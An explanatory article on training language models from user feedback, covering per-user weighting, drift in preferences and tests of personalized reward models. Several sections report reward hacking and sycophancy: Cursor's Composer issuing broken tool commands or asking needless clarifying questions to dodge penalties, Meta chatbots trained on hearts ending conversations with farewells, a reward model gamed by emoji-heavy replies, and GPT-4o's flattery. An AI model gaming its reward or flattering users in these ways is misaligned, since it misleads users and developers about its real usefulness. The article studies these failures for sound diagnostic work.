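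$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when $p$ is below 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two shows that users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so nearly all the benefit came from interrupting them less.

Suppose heavy users accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time and everyone else accepts it 10% of the time. If heavy users supply 67% of the cases, the pooled rate is 30%, and everyone sees the suggestion. If each user counts once, as in the example with ten heavy users in 1,000, the rate is about 10%, and no one sees it. Tab may partly avoid this problem because its input includes the user's code, which can indicate what kind of programmer is typing.

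Whose feedback should count also depends on the behaviour. If only 30 users ask for poems in Welsh, the other 970 should have little say in how the chatbot writes them. If 500 employees of one company rate answers by the same style guide, their votes are equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent ones, so the developer may want a cap for each organisation as well as each user. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, tailored to particular organisations. That would let a company have its house style without imposing it on anyone else.

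### Requiring support from different kinds of user

One vote per user still lets a large group outvote a small one. Suppose 700 users mostly chat and 300 mostly work with documents. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second like summaries, 55% of all users like them. A developer who requires a majority in both groups, similar to Community Notes, would not make summaries the default and would offer them only to users who like them.

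This rule can slow updates, because any group that the developer recognises can hold up a change that most people want, and each additional group adds another possible veto. The rule makes most sense for changes that an individual user would find hard to undo.

A milder method balances the training data without giving any group a veto. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. No single character could supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training. The team also controlled the mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths. However, the cap on each character doesn't limit how much data one user can supply by talking to many characters.

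### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer is the clearest public example of a shared language model that learns almost continuously from its users. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions with the current version. Before releasing the retrained model, Cursor tests it, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.

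Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for updating quickly. Training works best on outputs from the model being trained, and older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also say the signal is noisy and needs large batches, which limits how small and frequent the updates can be.

In live A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or new version, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the announcement gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. It also doesn't mention any per-user weighting or cap, so we can't tell whether the improvement was spread evenly or went mainly to the heaviest users.

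Cursor's two published failures came from how the team converted behaviour into rewards, not from unrepresentative users, so giving every user one vote would have prevented neither. At first, the team discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool such as the file reader. Because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised only code that it had written. The team noticed a steep fall in the editing rate and changed the reward.

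### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's general chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on a million replies to predict these "love" reactions, then used its predictions as a reward.

They had some reason to trust hearts. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, the predicted rate of hearts also correlated at 0.95 with the observed change in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained to get hearts, so the correlation might not hold for one that was.

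The team trained three versions with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and different weights on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most aggressively trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it answered a string of unclear messages with repeated farewells. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data. People often leave a heart when a conversation is over, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model therefore learned to favor replies that resemble the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot learned to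 produce them.

Hearts also came disproportionately from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A user who wanted a spreadsheet formula got a chattier model because other people had tapped a heart in quite different conversations.

The team's calculation treats the million prompts in each version as independent trials, with about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. But a few keen users could supply the moderate version's 97 extra hearts. If repeated reactions from the same people raised the variance by more than about 17%, that version's 9.7% increase would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The aggressive version's 28% increase would remain significant unless the variance were about nine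 times larger.

Nie and colleagues used a better measure for one of their two main results. "Engagement breadth" is how often each user was active during a week, averaged across users, so everybody counts equally. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all, which a few very heavy users can raise. Version 11 of their model increased breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. The larger increase in depth could mean that most active users chatted somewhat more or that a few chatted much more, so a developer should check how activity was distributed across users before counting it as a success.

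### Why one team stopped optimizing thumbs-up predictions

CharacterFlywheel's main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also built models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in online reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
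- They often give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative feedback differs between uses. The predictor can score well by recognising a romantic role-play, without judging the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction too much.

They also cite the failure of version 12. A reward model scored its replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had become good at getting high reward-model scores without pleasing users more. It also used far more emoji.

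The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule and improved engagement again. Three successes and one failure are weak evidence for an exact threshold, but disagreement between two reward models is a useful warning sign wherever the threshold is set.

Thumbs-up predictions still help to rank several candidate replies from the model, and the best ones enter the next training set. This limits the damage from a faulty predictor, because it only affects which of the model's own replies are selected. In direct reinforcement learning, the model can keep moving towards whatever the predictor overrates.

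### The GPT-4o rollback

The same weakness had already reached hundreds of millions of people through OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and promised more personalization.

Days later, OpenAI published a fuller account that gave more detail on why nobody stopped the release. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and launched the model.

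The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the earlier model, which took about a day.

The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. Training rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the test measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users liked flattery, it would raise both the reward and the test results. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour such as sycophancy even when the A/B results are positive.

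More personalization would not have solved this, since a user who rewards flattery would simply get a personal version that flatters.

### Three failures that look alike

From the outside, these episodes all look like user feedback making a model worse. The causes differ, though, and so do the remedies.

| Cause | Counting each user once | Separating shared from individual preferences | Other defences |
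|---|---|---|---|
| A few users' tastes spread to everyone | Removes most of the excess influence | Keeps those tastes in the users' own versions | Support across groups |
| Nearly all users share a bias | No help | No help | A standard that doesn't depend on users' approval |
| Someone manipulates the feedback | Limits what one account can do | Unreliable, because it assumes honest feedback | Security checks, review and a way to undo updates |

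A few users' tastes can leak into the shared model through the way ratings are counted, as in the example of the ten heavy raters, but leakage can also happen after the developer has labelled a preference correctly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely as any other to mention them.

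The habit spread beyond the Nerdy instruction. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. The reward came from OpenAI rather than from users' votes, but the same thing could happen in any system that trains shared weights on individual preferences. Labeling the data doesn't guarantee that the model will apply what it learns only when that label is present. The developer has to test the model with every personal setting switched off, and storing individual preferences outside the shared weights is safer still.

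Splitting the feedback can't remove a shared bias, just as it can't remove users' polite thanks for failed attempts. If users on average overrate flattering answers by $b$, their feedback is

$$y = m + b + d_i + e$$

Averaging leaves $m+b$, however many users give feedback.

There is decent evidence for such a bias. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, for example by undermining their own judgement. This held across subjects. A large minority can raise an average, so neither result shows that nearly every user has the bias, but anything that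 raises the average ends up in the shared part.

The developer needs evidence from outside the ratings to correct a shared bias. Trained annotators can supply some of it, although they may like flattery too. Later outcomes are better evidence if users can tell, days after enjoying an answer, that it was bad advice. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding heart reactions only when a separate model judges the reply very helpful. A cheerful farewell would then get no reward unless the user was ready to leave.

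The statistics in the previous sections assume that people report what they want, so deliberate manipulation needs separate treatment. Researchers have shown that one user's feedback can change a shared model's behaviour for everyone. Per-user caps reduce this risk, but developers shouldn't rely on a method for measuring preferences to protect the model from attacks.

### How long to wait before release

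Fast updates do have benefits. Nie and colleagues trained one model on prompts from the latest version's conversations and another on prompts from earlier versions. The fresh prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily reinforcement learning increased clicks on suggested searches in a live test on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Because clicks were also the reward, this shows that the system kept up with what people clicked on, but it doesn't show that the suggestions served them better.

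Careful tests take longer than a fast update loop allows. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 51% to 50% in the share of satisfied users requires about 40,000 users in each arm. Detecting the same fall within a group that makes up 5% of users requires about 800,000 in each arm. An update can therefore pass a large test while making the product worse for a minority.

Meta's team ran each A/B test for a week, long enough for a five-hour loop to run more than 30 times. If each new version were 0.2% worse than the last on some measure, the drop would probably be too small to detect in any single comparison, but the loss after a week would be over 6%. The developer should therefore compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor, and keep a small random group of users on the older model for several weeks.

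A fast loop could still make small adjustments within limits the developer has already tested. Changes to tone, how readily the model agrees with people, or when it ends a conversation could wait for a longer trial and for reviewers who can overrule the ratings.

Undoing a bad update can also take more than restoring the previous model. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data already contained many goblin examples. The company therefore had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins. A developer who trains on a model's own outputs needs a record of which version produced each one in order to remove a withdrawn version's outputs from the training data.

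## Telling a change in shared norms from a change in users

Feedback on long answers can get steadily worse because people in general have come to prefer short ones, or because the chatbot has attracted users who never liked long answers. The developer has to tell these causes apart and decide how fast the model should react in the meantime.

Under the one-period weights, the fraction of each surprise assigned to the shared part depends on $P$, the uncertainty in the shared estimate. If norms never changed, $P$ would shrink towards zero as feedback accumulated, and new feedback would eventually have almost no effect on that estimate. Because norms do change, some uncertainty has to be added back to $P$ each period.

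### How fast to follow a moving norm

Suppose the shared part changes by a random step with variance $q$ each period, and each period's average feedback measures it with error variance $r$. If nine new users each give one rating, the earlier variances of 4 for taste and 5 for noise give $r = (4 + 5)/9 = 1$.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, repeats two steps. It adds $q$ to $P$, since the norm may have moved since the last measurement. It then moves the estimate towards the new feedback by the gain $w = P/(P+r)$, which reduces the uncertainty to $(1-w)P$. Eventually the two steps balance, and the uncertainty before each measurement settles at

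$$P=\frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4qr}}{2}$$

From then on the gain is constant, and the estimate is an exponentially weighted average in which each period's feedback counts $1-w$ times as much as the next period's. John Muth showed in 1960 that such an average gives the best forecast of a quantity that moves in this way.

The assumed drift variance determines how late the learner is. With $r=1$:

| Assumed drift variance | Gain | Periods to absorb half of a sudden change | Periods to absorb 90% | Delay behind a steady trend |
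|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7 | 23 | 9.5 periods |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 69 | 230 | 99.5 periods |

Choosing the lower drift variance keeps a few users' quirks out of the shared model, but it also makes the learner ten times slower to adapt when norms really change. The next table gives the expected squared error of each choice.

| True drift variance | Learner assumes 0.01 | Learner assumes 0.0001 |
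|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

Wrongly assuming that shared norms are stable adds 0.40 to the error, compared with only 0.04 for wrongly assuming that they can change, although each mistake multiplies the error by about five.

Accounting for quirks through $r$ is safer, which means counting each user once and using a realistic estimate of how much tastes differ. The gain can then rise as more people give feedback. With 900 new users per period, $r$ falls to 0.01. If the drift variance is also 0.01, the correct gain is 0.62, so the learner absorbs most of a sudden change in the first period. A learner that assumes a drift variance of 0.0001 has a gain of only 0.095 and still needs seven periods to absorb half of the change.

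Using a plain running average assumes no drift. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) uses one to track the typical reward for each group of users during training, so that each answer's reward is compared with its own group's average. After 1,000 rewards, such an average needs another 1,000 to absorb half of a sudden change. That may not matter in a short training run, but in a system that learns from live feedback, the average would respond more slowly as feedback accumulated.

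### Three ways for an average to move

The filter follows the average regardless of why it changed. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's 1,000 users like blunt answers, and then 500 more people join, 75% of whom like them. The share rises to 45% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Each user counts as +1 if they like blunt answers and −1 if they dislike them. The average rises from −0.4 to −0.1. The same rise would occur without any newcomers if all 1,000 users came to like blunt answers slightly more, or if 150 of them went from disliking blunt answers to liking them.

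| What happened | Change in the original users' scores | Correct change to the shared part | Correct change to the original users' individual parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's liking grew | +0.3 for all | +0.3 | None |
| Some users switched sides | +2 for 150, none for 850 | +0.3 | +1.7 for the 150, −0.3 for the 850 |
| New users joined | None | +0.3 | −0.3 for all |

The shared part rises by 0.3 in every row, because it is the average over current users, and a typical newcomer now wants blunter answers. The rows differ in what should happen to existing users. If the developer mistakes an influx of newcomers for a change in norms and leaves the individual parts unchanged, all 1,000 original users get blunter answers than they want.

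Following the same people through time separates these cases. If nobody has left,

$$\text{change in average} = \text{change among returning users} + s\,(\text{newcomers' average} - \text{returning users' average})$$

where $s$ is the newcomers' share of all users. In the example, the returning users haven't changed, and the newcomers average 0.5, so the rise is $\tfrac13(0.5+0.4)=0.3$.

The average can also stay flat when users' preferences change. If every original user's liking had fallen by 0.3 while the newcomers averaged 0.2, the overall average would have stayed at −0.4.

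If people who hate blunt answers leave, the average rating of those answers rises even though the remaining users rate them as before, so the developer also needs to check what the people who left thought before they went. Returning users will also give a better model higher ratings without having changed their standards, so they should rate some of the same answers each time.

### Adding up small surprises

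One user's feedback can rarely reveal a change in norms. With a noise variance of 5, a single rating typically differs from the user's real opinion by 2.2 points, enough to hide a shift of 0.3. But if 1,000 returning users each give one rating, the developer can subtract an accurate prediction for each user from that user's rating and average the differences. This average has a standard error of 0.07, so a common shift of 0.3 is more than four standard errors from zero.

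The average alone can't show whether everyone moved a little or 150 users moved a lot, but the spread can help. The variance of the surprises stays at 5 if everyone moves by the same amount, and rises to about 5.5 if 150 users move by 2 points each. With one rating per user, the estimated variance has a standard error of 0.22, so the difference is barely detectable. With four ratings per user, it would be obvious.

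The predictions have to come from a frozen copy of the model, because in a live system each user's individual part gradually absorbs the shift and the prediction errors disappear before anyone adds them up. Even then, the developer can watch for individual parts that all drift the same way, which is the usual symptom of lag.

For continuous monitoring, statisticians use a cumulative sum. If $\bar s_t$ is the average surprise on day $t$, the developer tracks

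$$S_t=\max(0,\; S_{t-1}+\bar s_t-0.15)$$

and investigates when $S_t$ passes a threshold. The allowance of 0.15 cancels small random rises, while a lasting shift of 0.3 adds about 0.15 a day. With 100 returning users a day and a threshold of 1.1, a standard approximation gives a detection time of about eight days and a false alarm about once in ten years.

Those figures assume that users' noise is independent. If the noise has a correlation of just 0.1 between users within a day, perhaps because of an outage or a news story, the standard error of the daily average more than triples. The same rule would then raise a false alarm every week or two. The developer should therefore look for the cause of an alarm and question a panel of users before changing the model.

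### Five years of film ratings

Netflix's data show how these changes look in practice. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, extended the Netflix Prize model so that most of its terms could change with time $t$:

$$\hat r_{ij}(t)=\mu+b_j(t)+a_i(t)+q_j\cdot p_i(t)$$

A film's popularity $b_j$ has a separate correction for each period of about ten weeks. A user's scoring habit $a_i$ has a fixed level, a gradual trend and an adjustment for each day the user rated films. The user's tastes $p_i$ vary in the same way. Only the film's description $q_j$ stays fixed, since a film doesn't change after its release.

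Koren first tested the model without the taste term:

| What may change over time | Typical error, in stars |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Also users' habits, gradually | 0.9731 |
| Also users' habits, day by day | 0.9605 |

The daily adjustments account for about two thirds of the total improvement. Koren suggests that they may reflect a passing mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. Much of what looks like a change in the user is therefore gone the next day, though some change lasts. In the full model with 200 taste dimensions, allowing for change over time cut the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799.

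Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight. Predictions improved as the decay slowed, and were best with no decay. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings still helped to show which films appeal to the same people. With few ratings per user, discarding that information hurt predictions more than it helped.

In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. One possible explanation Koren considered is that Netflix had become better at matching people with films, through a better recommender or a clearer website. Its recommendations drove 60% of rentals, so an improvement could have changed what people watched and rated. Another is that Netflix might have changed the labels on the stars. Five stars might once have meant "superb movie" and later "loved it", an easier standard to meet.

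Better matching changes which films people rate, and new labels change how they use the scale, so either could raise ratings without any change in people's taste in films. New labels should raise ratings even for films that Netflix chose at random, whereas better matching shouldn't. A chatbot developer who sees thumbs-up rates jump after a redesign of the feedback button faces the same question, and could answer it by showing some users the old button.

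### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply the shortcut that failed for Koren to language models, with better results. Their method, non-stationary DPO, multiplies the training loss for a preference pair from time $t$ by

$$\gamma^{T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This is exponential smoothing applied to whole comparisons. With $\gamma=0.95$, a pair counts half as much as one collected about 14 periods later.

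The team created the drift artificially. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the pairs from the earlier of 100 time periods, and a different reward model labelled the rest. When the switch came late and the two models disagreed on nearly every pair, the method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. It had no advantage when they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, but it also did no worse than ordinary DPO when preferences didn't drift. In another experiment, survey answers shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The method's accuracy was above 60%, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could infer the trend made little difference.

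These results are compatible with Koren's. Discounting old data helps when most of it has become wrong, as in the most extreme of these simulations. Netflix users mostly kept their preferences, and those who changed did so at different times and in different directions.

A developer also has to choose $\gamma$ without knowing when norms will change, whereas the team calculated it for one of its datasets from the known date of the switch. Because the method does not use information about who made each comparison, it adapts to an influx of new users just as readily as to a change of mind among existing ones.

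### Forgetting only where predictions fail

When a user who wanted short answers starts to prefer long ones, what the system has learned about that user's taste for formality may still be right. Discounting all the old data throws that knowledge away. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026), published in November, proposes a method for forgetting selectively.

PEARL chooses one of several ready-made answers to show a user and learns from the rating. A small neural network converts each user and answer into a list of features $g$ and predicts the rating. A matrix records how uncertain the system is about each combination of features. In the ordinary version of this method, every rating reduces the uncertainty, so the system eventually stops testing alternatives even if its predictions have gone wrong.

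PEARL also keeps a running average of its recent errors for each user. If a new error is larger than that average, it adds

$$\eta\,(\text{rating}-\text{prediction})^2\,gg^\top$$

to the uncertainty matrix, where $\eta$ is a small constant. This raises uncertainty only along the features of the answer it misjudged, and a cap stops the uncertainty from exceeding its starting level. The system then tries more alternatives in that area until its predictions recover.

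Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM ratings and created the drift themselves by inverting all the ratings of some users after initial training, so that each of these users' highest-rated answer became the lowest-rated. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

| Users inverted | PEARL | Without selective forgetting | Always show the predicted best | No updates | Random choice |
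|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Continuing to update the model helped most. With three quarters of users inverted, a model that stopped learning did worse than chance. Selective forgetting added about 2.5 points at the two higher levels of drift and almost nothing at 25%. A method that judged uncertainty from only the most recent 1,000 observations scored 0.560 with half the users inverted, barely better than chance. With no drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and always showing the predicted best answer scored 0.684, so protecting against drift barely lowered the score.

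Ten passes through the same conversations overstate how well PEARL would do in live use, because real users don't have each conversation ten times. After a single pass, always showing the predicted best answer beat PEARL by 1.3 points when 25% of users had their preferences inverted. The two were level at 50%, and PEARL led by 4.7 points at 75%. PEARL's advantage in live use may therefore depend on a large share of users changing their preferences.

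The imposed drift also differs from the problem that motivated the method. Inverting all of a user's ratings reverses every preference, including the taste for formality that was supposed to stay the same. It changes the shared preferences too, since inverted users dislike what most people like. With half the users inverted, the population shares few preferences. With three quarters inverted, most users agree again, but on the opposite preferences. That may be why PEARL and several other methods scored higher at 75% than at 50%.

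### Correcting one user's memory

A system that stores preferences as text can respond to a change much faster. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, an agent that keeps a separate memory for each user. If a request is ambiguous and the memory doesn't help, the agent asks before acting. If the user corrects the agent afterwards, it revises the memory.

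In one example, Kate asks for a drink, and the agent learns that she likes Coke. The next day it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she says she prefers tea when she feels that way. Later it brings her tea when she is sleepy, but by then she has switched to coffee. Being able to ask in advance would not have prevented the last mistake, because the agent had a clear note that she preferred tea and no reason to doubt it.

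Liang and colleagues support this with a proof. If a user's preferences change occasionally and the agent never learns from corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of requests. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one mistake per change, leaving aside ambiguous requests. In simulated household and shopping tasks where users' preferences changed partway through, the agent with both kinds of feedback did better than versions with only one kind or with no memory.

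The proof assumes that a correction reveals what the user wants from then on, which is equivalent to a filter gain of 1. This suits an explicit statement such as "I prefer coffee now", but it would be too risky for thumbs-downs, since half or more of them might be noise.

Separate memories are also inefficient when a preference changes for everyone, because no user benefits from anyone else's corrections. A developer could update the shared default when many users make similar corrections, after checking that these come from returning users.

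### Two years of stated preferences

How much drift to assume depends on how quickly people's wishes for AI change. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) followed 530 PRISM participants from late 2023 to September 2025 and included an experiment comparing personalized models. Because the panel contains the same people at both dates, newcomers can't explain any change in it.

Participants used language models much more often than before. The share who used them every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Their stated preferences changed much less. When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their views. When invited to edit it, 46.8% did, changing about 121 characters on average.

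The team sorted the wishes in these descriptions into 20 groups. Only the wish for personalized guidance, meaning help tailored to the individual user, became significantly more common. The share of people who wanted it rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

The panel probably overstates stability. People who see their old answer and only have to approve or edit it will tend to keep it, though some would have written something different on a blank page. Only about a third of the original 1,500 participants returned. The rise in demand for personalization is also uncertain, because participants edited their descriptions after an experiment in which they repeatedly answered questions about how personalized each model felt.

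People can also keep the same general preference while changing what they mean by it. Someone who asked for "concise" answers in both years may have had 200 words in mind the first time and 50 the second. The panel therefore supports a low drift variance for broad principles, such as honesty or politeness, but provides little evidence about length, tone or the number of warnings. A developer could use different gains for these specific preferences than for the broad principles.

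About 28 of the 530 people used language models daily in 2023, and about 171 did in 2025. A model that learns from usage logs, with every interaction weighted equally, would therefore learn from a very different mix of people in the two years, even if no one's preferences had changed.

None of these studies measures how long a deployed language model takes to follow a change in norms. Koren studied film ratings, PRISM-X recorded what people said they wanted, and the other experiments used drift that the researchers created. A developer could measure the delay by asking the same panel to compare the same answers every month. If each person gives one rating a month with a noise variance of 5, a panel of 1,000 would measure the average change between two months with a standard error of 0.1 points. The delay is the number of months between the panel's preference moving halfway to its new level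 and the default answers for new users doing the same.

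## Testing whether the individual part is real

A personalized model fits different parameters to different users even if they all have the same taste. It may also be more accurate than a shared model only because the extra parameters corrected a flaw that affected everyone. The developer needs to know whether a user's individual part predicts that user's choices better than the shared part does, and better than another user's individual part would.

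Eldagla and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on Reward Basis Decomposition, which adds a deviation for each user to a reward direction that all users share. They found that the shared direction was useful, but found no sign that the deviations helped predict real people's choices.

### Switching the user part off

The simplest test is to set every user's deviation to zero and see how much held-out accuracy falls. Eldagla and colleagues did this with 200 Community Alignment users who had each made at least 50 comparisons in English. Accuracy changed by 0.07 percentage points, well below the 0.19-point variation between runs.

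A heavy penalty could have caused this by holding the deviations near zero. The team therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the deviations did not help with any of them. They also did not help the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

The shared part did raise accuracy, from 64% for the pretrained reward model to about 67%. Training accuracy was 72.5%, so the model had overfitted only a little. LoRe had memorized nearly all its training pairs and scored 3 points below the pretrained model on the same test. With a single basis function, it could memorize little and nearly matched the pretrained model.

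The team also fitted the model to 140 of the users and then adapted it to the other 60, changing only their deviations.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared score only | With a fitted deviation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

These losses are about as large as the variation between runs, so they could be due to chance. Still, the fitted deviations never improved on the shared score. Ideal shrinkage should cause no loss on average, because a strong enough penalty would leave the shared score unchanged. If the drop at five comparisons is real, the penalty was too weak for so little data.

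The result of this test also depends on what the developer compares the personalized model with. On PRISM, PLUS, Nam and colleagues' method that writes a summary of each user, beat an ordinary pooled reward model by 3.1 points. But distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores and uses no information about the user, beat the same pooled model by 2.0 points. Only the remaining 1.1 points clearly depend on information about the user. On 308 new users, PLUS did worst, scoring 59.7%, compared with 62.9% for the pooled model and 65.3% for the distributional model. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset relative to the variety of its users.

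### Giving users each other's parts

If a user part improves predictions, the next step is to score each user's held-out choices with the part fitted to another user, chosen at random. If the part captures real individual preferences, it should predict its own user's choices better than another user's part does. Eldagla and colleagues found a difference of about zero on both PRISM and Community Alignment.

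This test is especially useful for written profiles, which can sound personal but fit almost anyone. One PLUS summary describes a preference for clear explanations and a balance between detail and brevity. When Nam and colleagues gave such summaries to GPT-4o, its accuracy in predicting new users' choices rose from 65.9% to 72.1%. GPT-4.1 scored about 74% with or without them. Because GPT-4.1 did better without a summary than GPT-4o did with one, the summaries may mainly have given GPT-4o information about what PRISM users like in general. If so, another user's summary would have helped GPT-4o nearly as much.

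The average difference can hide a benefit to a minority. Suppose 90% of users belong to one camp and 10% to another. A user and a randomly chosen stranger are then in the same camp 82% of the time, so swapping their individual parts usually changes little. But a user in the minority would get a majority user's part 90% of the time. The developer should therefore look at how the differences vary between users as well as at their average.

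### Planting a preference

Finding no individual part could mean that users have no individual tastes or that the method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked the method by planting preferences in the data and trying to recover them.

Testing began with 60 artificial users, each with a mix of likes and dislikes across ten traits of the answers. All 60 judged answers from the same pool of 1,200. If the answers had been written separately for each user, one shared direction could have learned to recognise which answer was written for the person judging it. The method would then have appeared to personalize even if it had learned no individual preferences. In one run, a single direction for all users correctly predicted 52% of held-out choices, another user's direction 58%, and the user's own direction 91%. Averaged over four runs, the user's own direction beat another user's by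 40 percentage points.

The team then planted a preference in PRISM's real answer pairs. They removed users' existing preferences along one direction, then split the users into two groups and gave them opposite preferences along it. With 15 comparisons per user, test accuracy was 54% without the planted preference and 83% with it.

Given these results, the null finding is evidence against PRISM users falling into two camps with tastes as strong as the planted ones, since the method would have found such camps from about the same amount of data. But even the weakest planted taste was half the size of the typical difference between two answers' embeddings, and it accounted for about a fifth of the squared difference after planting. Real tastes may be much weaker and may point in many directions. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own planted direction.

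Both experiments also defined a taste as a direction in the embedding, the list of numbers that the pretrained model computes from an answer. They therefore tested whether the method can find a taste that the embedding represents, but not whether the embedding represents what real people care about. A stricter test would define the taste by a property of the text itself, for example by relabelling the data so that half the users usually choose the shorter answer. Gradually weakening that taste would show the weakest one that the embedding and the method together can detect.

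### Running the system with nothing to find

The opposite check is to remove all real preferences from the data and see whether the system still detects any. Eldagla and colleagues reversed each recorded choice with a probability of one half and refitted the model. Accuracy fell to 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A check like this has to cover the whole pipeline, as a fault in LoRe's released code shows. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with added brackets and quotation marks. The model could tell the two apart by punctuation alone. The same marks appeared in the test data, which is why held-out accuracy was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers alike, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model.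 They say private correspondence with LoRe's developers supports this explanation. They also found that the code took its reference direction from the wrong layer of the pretrained model.

Randomly reversing choices after the formatting step would not have exposed the punctuation fault, because the marks would no longer have predicted the recorded winner. The developer has to shuffle the raw choices first and then run every later step. The faulty code would still have added brackets to the shuffled "rejected" answers, and the model's accuracy of near 98% on random choices would have revealed the fault.

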